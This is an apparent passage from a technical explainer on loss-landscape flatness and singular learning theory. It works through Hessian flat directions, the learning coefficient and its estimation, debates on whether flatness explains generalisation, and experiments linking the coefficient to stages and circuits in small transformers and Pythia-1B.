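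The 2025 paper *SLT for AI Safety* still recommends studying the shape of the loss, because models that behave alike in training may behave differently in use.

### Overlapping features and flat directions

Suppose a network f with weights θ trains on n examples, and the loss is ½Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Differentiating twice gives the Hessian entry for the weights θⱼ and θₖ:

Hⱼₖ = Σᵢ (∂f(xᵢ)/∂θⱼ)(∂f(xᵢ)/∂θₖ) + Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∂²f(xᵢ)/∂θⱼ∂θₖ.

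At an interpolating solution every error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ is zero, so only the first sum remains. For each weight, we can list how strongly each training output responds to a change in it. The Hessian entry for two weights is the inner product of their lists. McDougall and colleagues call these responses the network's features.

If a combination of weight changes leaves every training output unchanged to first order, the curvature in that direction is zero. Each redundancy among the features therefore creates a flat direction, and large, independent features create steep ones.

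Their example is the model f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos x, whose features are a constant, x and cos x. The table gives each feature's value on the inputs −1, 0 and 1.

| Weight | Feature | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| θ₁ | x | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| θ₂ | cos x | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 |

The Hessian has rows (3, 0, 2.08), (0, 2, 0) and (2.08, 0, 1.58), and its eigenvalues are about 4.49, 2 and 0.09. The eigenvalue 2 comes from x alone, which is orthogonal to the other two features. The other eigenvalues come from the constant and the cosine, which are nearly parallel, since the angle between their lists has a cosine of 0.95.

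Raising θ₀ by 0.81 and θ₂ by 0.58 changes every training output by more than 1 and raises the loss by 2.24. Raising θ₀ by 0.58 and lowering θ₂ by 0.81 moves the weights equally far, but the effects of these two changes on the outputs mostly cancel, so the outputs change by only 0.14, −0.23 and 0.14, and the loss rises by 0.05.

If we drop the input 0 from the training set, cos x is 0.54 on both remaining inputs, so it is a multiple of the constant and the smallest eigenvalue becomes zero. We can then lower θ₂ by 1 and raise θ₀ by 0.54 without changing the training loss, but the prediction at x = 0 falls by 0.46. Moving along a flat direction may therefore change the function at inputs where the training data do not constrain it.

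The model is linear in its weights, so all its solutions are equally sharp, as in linear regression. Spencer Becker-Kahn objected in the comments that this makes the example unusually clean. In a network with hidden layers, the responses depend on the weights, and the overlap between features can differ from one solution to the next.

Becker-Kahn also questioned whether these responses are features in the usual sense. In the last layer they are, because the output's response to a unit's outgoing weight is the unit's own output. In earlier layers, the response also depends on later weights and on the slopes of the activation functions. Lucius Bushnaq, who co-wrote the post, replied that the derivation was only "a suggestive hint" about how to define independent features. Bushnaq also thought the field was far from any concrete claim about which goals training selects.

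### Hebbar's argument about discarded information

Hebbar counts flat directions instead of measuring how steep the others are. The Hessian of an interpolating solution has as many non-zero eigenvalues as there are linearly independent output gradients among the training examples. A network with 100 weights and 20 examples therefore has at least 80 flat directions, and more if the gradients are linearly dependent. Rescaling can change the size of the non-zero eigenvalues but not their number, so the rescaling objection doesn't apply to this count.

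According to Hebbar, gradients usually become dependent because the network discards information that distinguishes its inputs. Suppose all 20 examples produce the same activations at some layer. Every weight after that layer then has the same effect on all 20 outputs, so the gradients can differ only in the weights before it. If there are 10 such weights, the gradients span at most 11 dimensions. The network then has at least 89 flat directions instead of 80. ReLUs can strengthen the effect, because the weights that feed into an inactive unit have no effect through that unit.

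A network with three weights shows this. Let f(x) = c + a·ReLU(wx), and let the training inputs be −1 and −2, both with label 0. The weights c = 0, a = 1 and w = 1 fit the data, and the hidden unit is inactive on both inputs. Changing a or w slightly doesn't affect the loss, so there are two flat directions. The weights c = 0, a = 0 and w = −1 also fit the data, but the hidden unit now returns 1 and 2, which distinguishes the inputs. Changing a now raises the loss, leaving w as the only flat direction.

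The solution that discards information is the flatter one, as Hebbar's argument predicts. It also computes the more complex function, since it returns x for every positive input, whereas the other solution returns zero everywhere. Discarding a distinction between training inputs does not ensure sensible behaviour on new ones.

Becker-Kahn thought the argument might restate low rank instead of explaining it. If losing information means that a function can't tell some inputs apart, the function is constant along some directions, and its derivative in those directions is zero almost by definition. The supporting theorem is also a standard fact about smooth functions, and Becker-Kahn doubted that it could lead to a substantial discovery about neural networks unless the argument used more of their structure. Hebbar replied that the mathematics was only groundwork, and asked what else could plausibly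 cause low rank.

The criticism applies most strongly to the general calculus, which holds for any smooth f. The claim about merged activations uses the layered structure of a network and identifies where the dependence comes from. But it does not establish whether training prefers the resulting solutions, which alignment researchers would need to know to make predictions.

### Whether training finds the flattest solutions

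Hebbar's first experiments did not support that preference. In networks with about 20 weights and four training examples, the number of flat directions was a poor predictor of which solution training would find. In further runs on very small datasets, adding weights made training less likely to reach a solution with extra flat directions, but the networks generalised more consistently from run to run.

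*Broad Basins and Data Compression*, the product of an eight-day project in 2022, tested the same idea on the two-input XOR task, which has only four possible examples. For each of several layer sizes, the researchers trained a network from 150 random starting points and counted the near-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian at each solution. They expected most runs to end with the largest possible number of these eigenvalues, reasoning that a basin with more flat directions should attract more starting points.

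The most common count was slightly below the maximum, and solutions with the maximum count became rarer as the layers grew. Training therefore often reached wide basins, but it reached the widest ones less often than the researchers had expected.

One explanation they suggest is that slightly narrower basins exist in more copies. Swapping hidden units leaves a network's function unchanged, so a solution that uses 2 of 10 interchangeable units has 45 versions, while one that uses 5 has 252. A commenter added that the number of flat directions describes only the floor of a basin. A narrow basin with a flat floor can be harder to fall into than a wide one that tapers to a point, so the steepness of the walls should matter too.

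The experiment also cannot test whether wide basins generalise, even with better statistics. The four training examples are all the possible inputs, so every network that fits them has learned XOR perfectly. The experiment can still show which basins training reaches.

### The learning coefficient

Counting zero eigenvalues doesn't distinguish a direction in which the loss is constant from one in which it rises slowly at first. If the loss is u⁴, its second derivative at u = 0 is zero, just as it is for a weight that has no effect, but moving u away from 0 still raises the loss.

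Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, separates these cases. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, to neural networks in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The loss u⁴ is within ε of its minimum when |u| is at most ε^(1/4), so λ = ¼.

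By the same reasoning, λ is ½ for the loss u² and zero for an unused weight. It is also ½ for (u + v)², even with two weights, because raising u and lowering v by the same amount does not change the loss. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes λ as the number of bits needed to specify a weight setting whose loss is half as far above the minimum, because halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ.

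A lower coefficient means a flatter minimum, but in a different sense from a lower Hessian trace. The losses u² and 100u² have the same coefficient because the volume shrinks at the same rate in both. All the minima of the two-weight network a·w·x have a coefficient of ½, however we rescale the weights. In the cosine example λ is 1.5, and the direction with eigenvalue 0.09 contributes as much to it as the one with 4.49. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) prefer the coefficient to the Hessian's trace, largest eigenvalue and rank because these don't measure how fast the loss rises along a direction of zero curvature.

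To estimate λ, researchers randomly sample weights near their trained values, favouring those with low loss, and average the rise in loss. A step in a steep direction raises the loss more, but the sampled weights vary less in that direction, and the two effects cancel. After scaling, each direction with quadratic loss contributes ½, whatever its curvature.

In practice the sampler also needs a term that keeps the weights close to where they started. A direction with curvature μ then contributes only ½·sμ/(1 + sμ), where s is larger if the sampler penalises the loss more heavily or lets the weights move further. For the cosine model the estimate rises from 1.21 at s = 10 to 1.49 at s = 1,000. The weakly constrained direction contributes close to ½ only when s is large.

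The theory uses Bayes' theorem to connect the coefficient λ with learning. For a large number of examples n, the negative logarithm of the posterior probability near a solution is approximately nL + λ ln n, up to a constant, where L is the average loss per example. If two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower λ has the higher posterior probability. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 1 in λ makes that solution about 10,000 times as probable as the other, ignoring smaller terms.

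A solution with a higher coefficient can still be more probable if it has a lower loss. Suppose its loss is lower by 0.01 and its coefficient is higher by 10. The two solutions are equally probable when 0.01n = 10 ln n, at about 9,100 examples. The flatter solution is more probable until that point, after which the more accurate one is.

SGD does not compute a Bayesian posterior, and Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between the two a hypothesis. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) likens the reasoning to the volume hypothesis.

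### Whether the coefficient explains generalisation

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. It proves that a Bayesian learner comes to favour a low learning coefficient, but not that a function with a low coefficient is simple. Whether it is simple depends on how the model maps weights to functions, which the theory's general theorems do not specify.

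Skalse supported this with a polynomial of degree four that has 15 weights. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to x⁴, whose coefficient is a product of five. The only training example is the point (1, 1), which many polynomials fit, including 1, x² and x⁴. Skalse held that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient because its weights can change in many ways without changing the function, and that the learner would therefore favour a needlessly complex answer.

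The example does not quite work. If we measure loss by how much the whole polynomial changes, each of its five terms adds ½ to λ, whether or not the term is zero, so every polynomial in the model has λ = 2.5. The logarithmic factor in the volume even favours polynomials whose higher terms are zero. In his reply, Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, was also unsure which function would have the lower coefficient, but he agreed that a model with the property Skalse wanted must exist.

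One such model is f(x) = a + (1 − u²)x⁴. It gives the function x⁴ at a = 0 and u = 0, where a small change in u alters the polynomial only in proportion to u², so the squared change is of order u⁴ and λ is ½ + ¼ = 0.75. It gives the constant 1 at a = 1 and u = 1, where λ is ½ + ½ = 1. Both functions pass through (1, 1), and the more complex one has the lower coefficient. This supports Skalse's general point that a low coefficient means a function takes little information to specify in a particular model, which need not match any ordinary idea of simplicity.

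Murfet largely accepted this. He thought singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than examples can generalise, but not why neural networks in particular do so on natural data, which would require facts about networks that the general theory does not contain. He saw the theory as more useful for understanding sudden changes during training, and the structures that emerge from them, than for solving that puzzle.

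Other replies defended a link between flatness and simplicity in actual networks. In a ReLU network with one input, a kink disappears if the pieces on either side of it line up. The parameters of the hidden unit that made the kink can then change, shifting its position along the straight line without changing the function, until it meets another kink. Simpler functions allow more of this movement. In AXRP's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet similarly distinguishes rescaling, which is possible throughout a ReLU network, from the interesting symmetries, which differ between solutions.

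Another commenter considered a network with four hidden units that learns from data produced by a network with three. The spare unit leaves extra flat directions, so the larger network should learn such data more easily. This resembles Buzaglo and colleagues' argument about random weights. Skalse answered that the commenter's argument assumes small networks describe the world well, which is the kind of assumption that must be added to the theory.

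*From SLT to AIT* (2025) gives a later bound that makes that assumption explicit. It considers a Bayesian learner that starts with equal belief in all weight settings within some region. Suppose one in a million of these settings, by volume, makes nearly the same predictions as a good reference network on every possible input. The learner's total loss then exceeds the reference network's by at most about 20 bits, plus a small allowance for the differences in their predictions. The bound holds even if the input distribution changes, because the predictions nearly match on every input. It is useful only if good networks occupy a reasonable share of the volume. It is still an open problem which architectures ensure this, and according to the post, polynomials probably don't.

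### Using the coefficient to track internal structure

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a small language model with about three million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in what the model had learned.

| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | To predict each token from the one before it |
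| 900 to 6,500 | Common short sequences, and the use of position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Attention heads that continue a sequence seen earlier in the text |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The match is suggestive, and similar stages appeared in runs with other random seeds. But the coefficient fell in the third stage even though the model was developing new mechanisms, and Hoogland and colleagues could not fully explain why. They also left open whether changes in the coefficient cause changes in structure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict such a transition before it happened.

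Wang and Murfet tried to control which algorithm a network learns by changing the coefficients of the competing solutions. They trained small transformers to judge whether a sequence of parentheses was correctly nested. The training set left out every incorrectly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, such as "))((", so a network could reach perfect training accuracy either by checking the nesting or by only counting. Testing on the omitted sequences shows which rule a network learned, because only a counting network accepts them.

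The researchers estimated how each training example affects each solution's coefficient. They then added sequences that should make one solution less flat than the other. Both rules give the same answer on every added sequence. They trained 100 new networks on each of the three training sets.

| Training set | Intended effect | Measured effect on the coefficient | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
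|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| Extra sequences that are nested except for two closing parentheses at the end | Raise it for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| Extra sequences with nearly equal counts | Raise it for counting | Fell for both, and most for nesting | 0.497 |

The first change worked as planned, and all 100 networks learned to count. The second also moved the networks in the intended direction, but it did so by making the nesting solution flatter, when it was supposed to make the counting solution less flat. In both cases the networks shifted towards the solution whose relative coefficient had fallen, as the theory predicts.

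This is stronger evidence than a match between two curves, because the researchers chose the data before seeing the outcome, but it still does not isolate the coefficient's effect. Sequences that look correctly nested until the last two characters may themselves teach a network to count, because they make the total the most useful clue. The added sequences would then change both the coefficient and the learned rule, without one causing the other.

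Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested the coefficient on a much larger language model, Pythia-1B. They first identified 26 of its 144 components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) as a circuit for matching brackets. They chose these only by altering components and observing the effect, so the choice did not depend on the geometry of the loss. At the end of training, removing components with a higher estimated coefficient tended to have a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64 across all 144.

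Within the region where the model's predictions stay about the same, ordinary curvature accounts for nearly all of the estimate, and the part beyond the quadratic approximation was typically about 0.03 per cent. Ji and colleagues also found that the usual samplers move each weight by several times its typical size, which changes the predictions. Earlier estimates for large models may therefore describe weights some distance from the trained solution.

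They then tracked the model across 154 training checkpoints. Changes in a component's Fisher trace, which measures total curvature, had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing that component. The correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's own effect with the median effect across the model, so much of the association is a shared trend. An estimate of the number of constrained directions was more specific to each component, but it hardly followed the growth of the bracket circuit, with a correlation of 0.09. As the circuit's components became more important, the loss grew steeper in directions that were already constrained, which does not change the number of constrained directions.

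The link between coefficient and importance also depends on the text. For brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit, the correlation at the end of training fell from 0.64 to 0.16.
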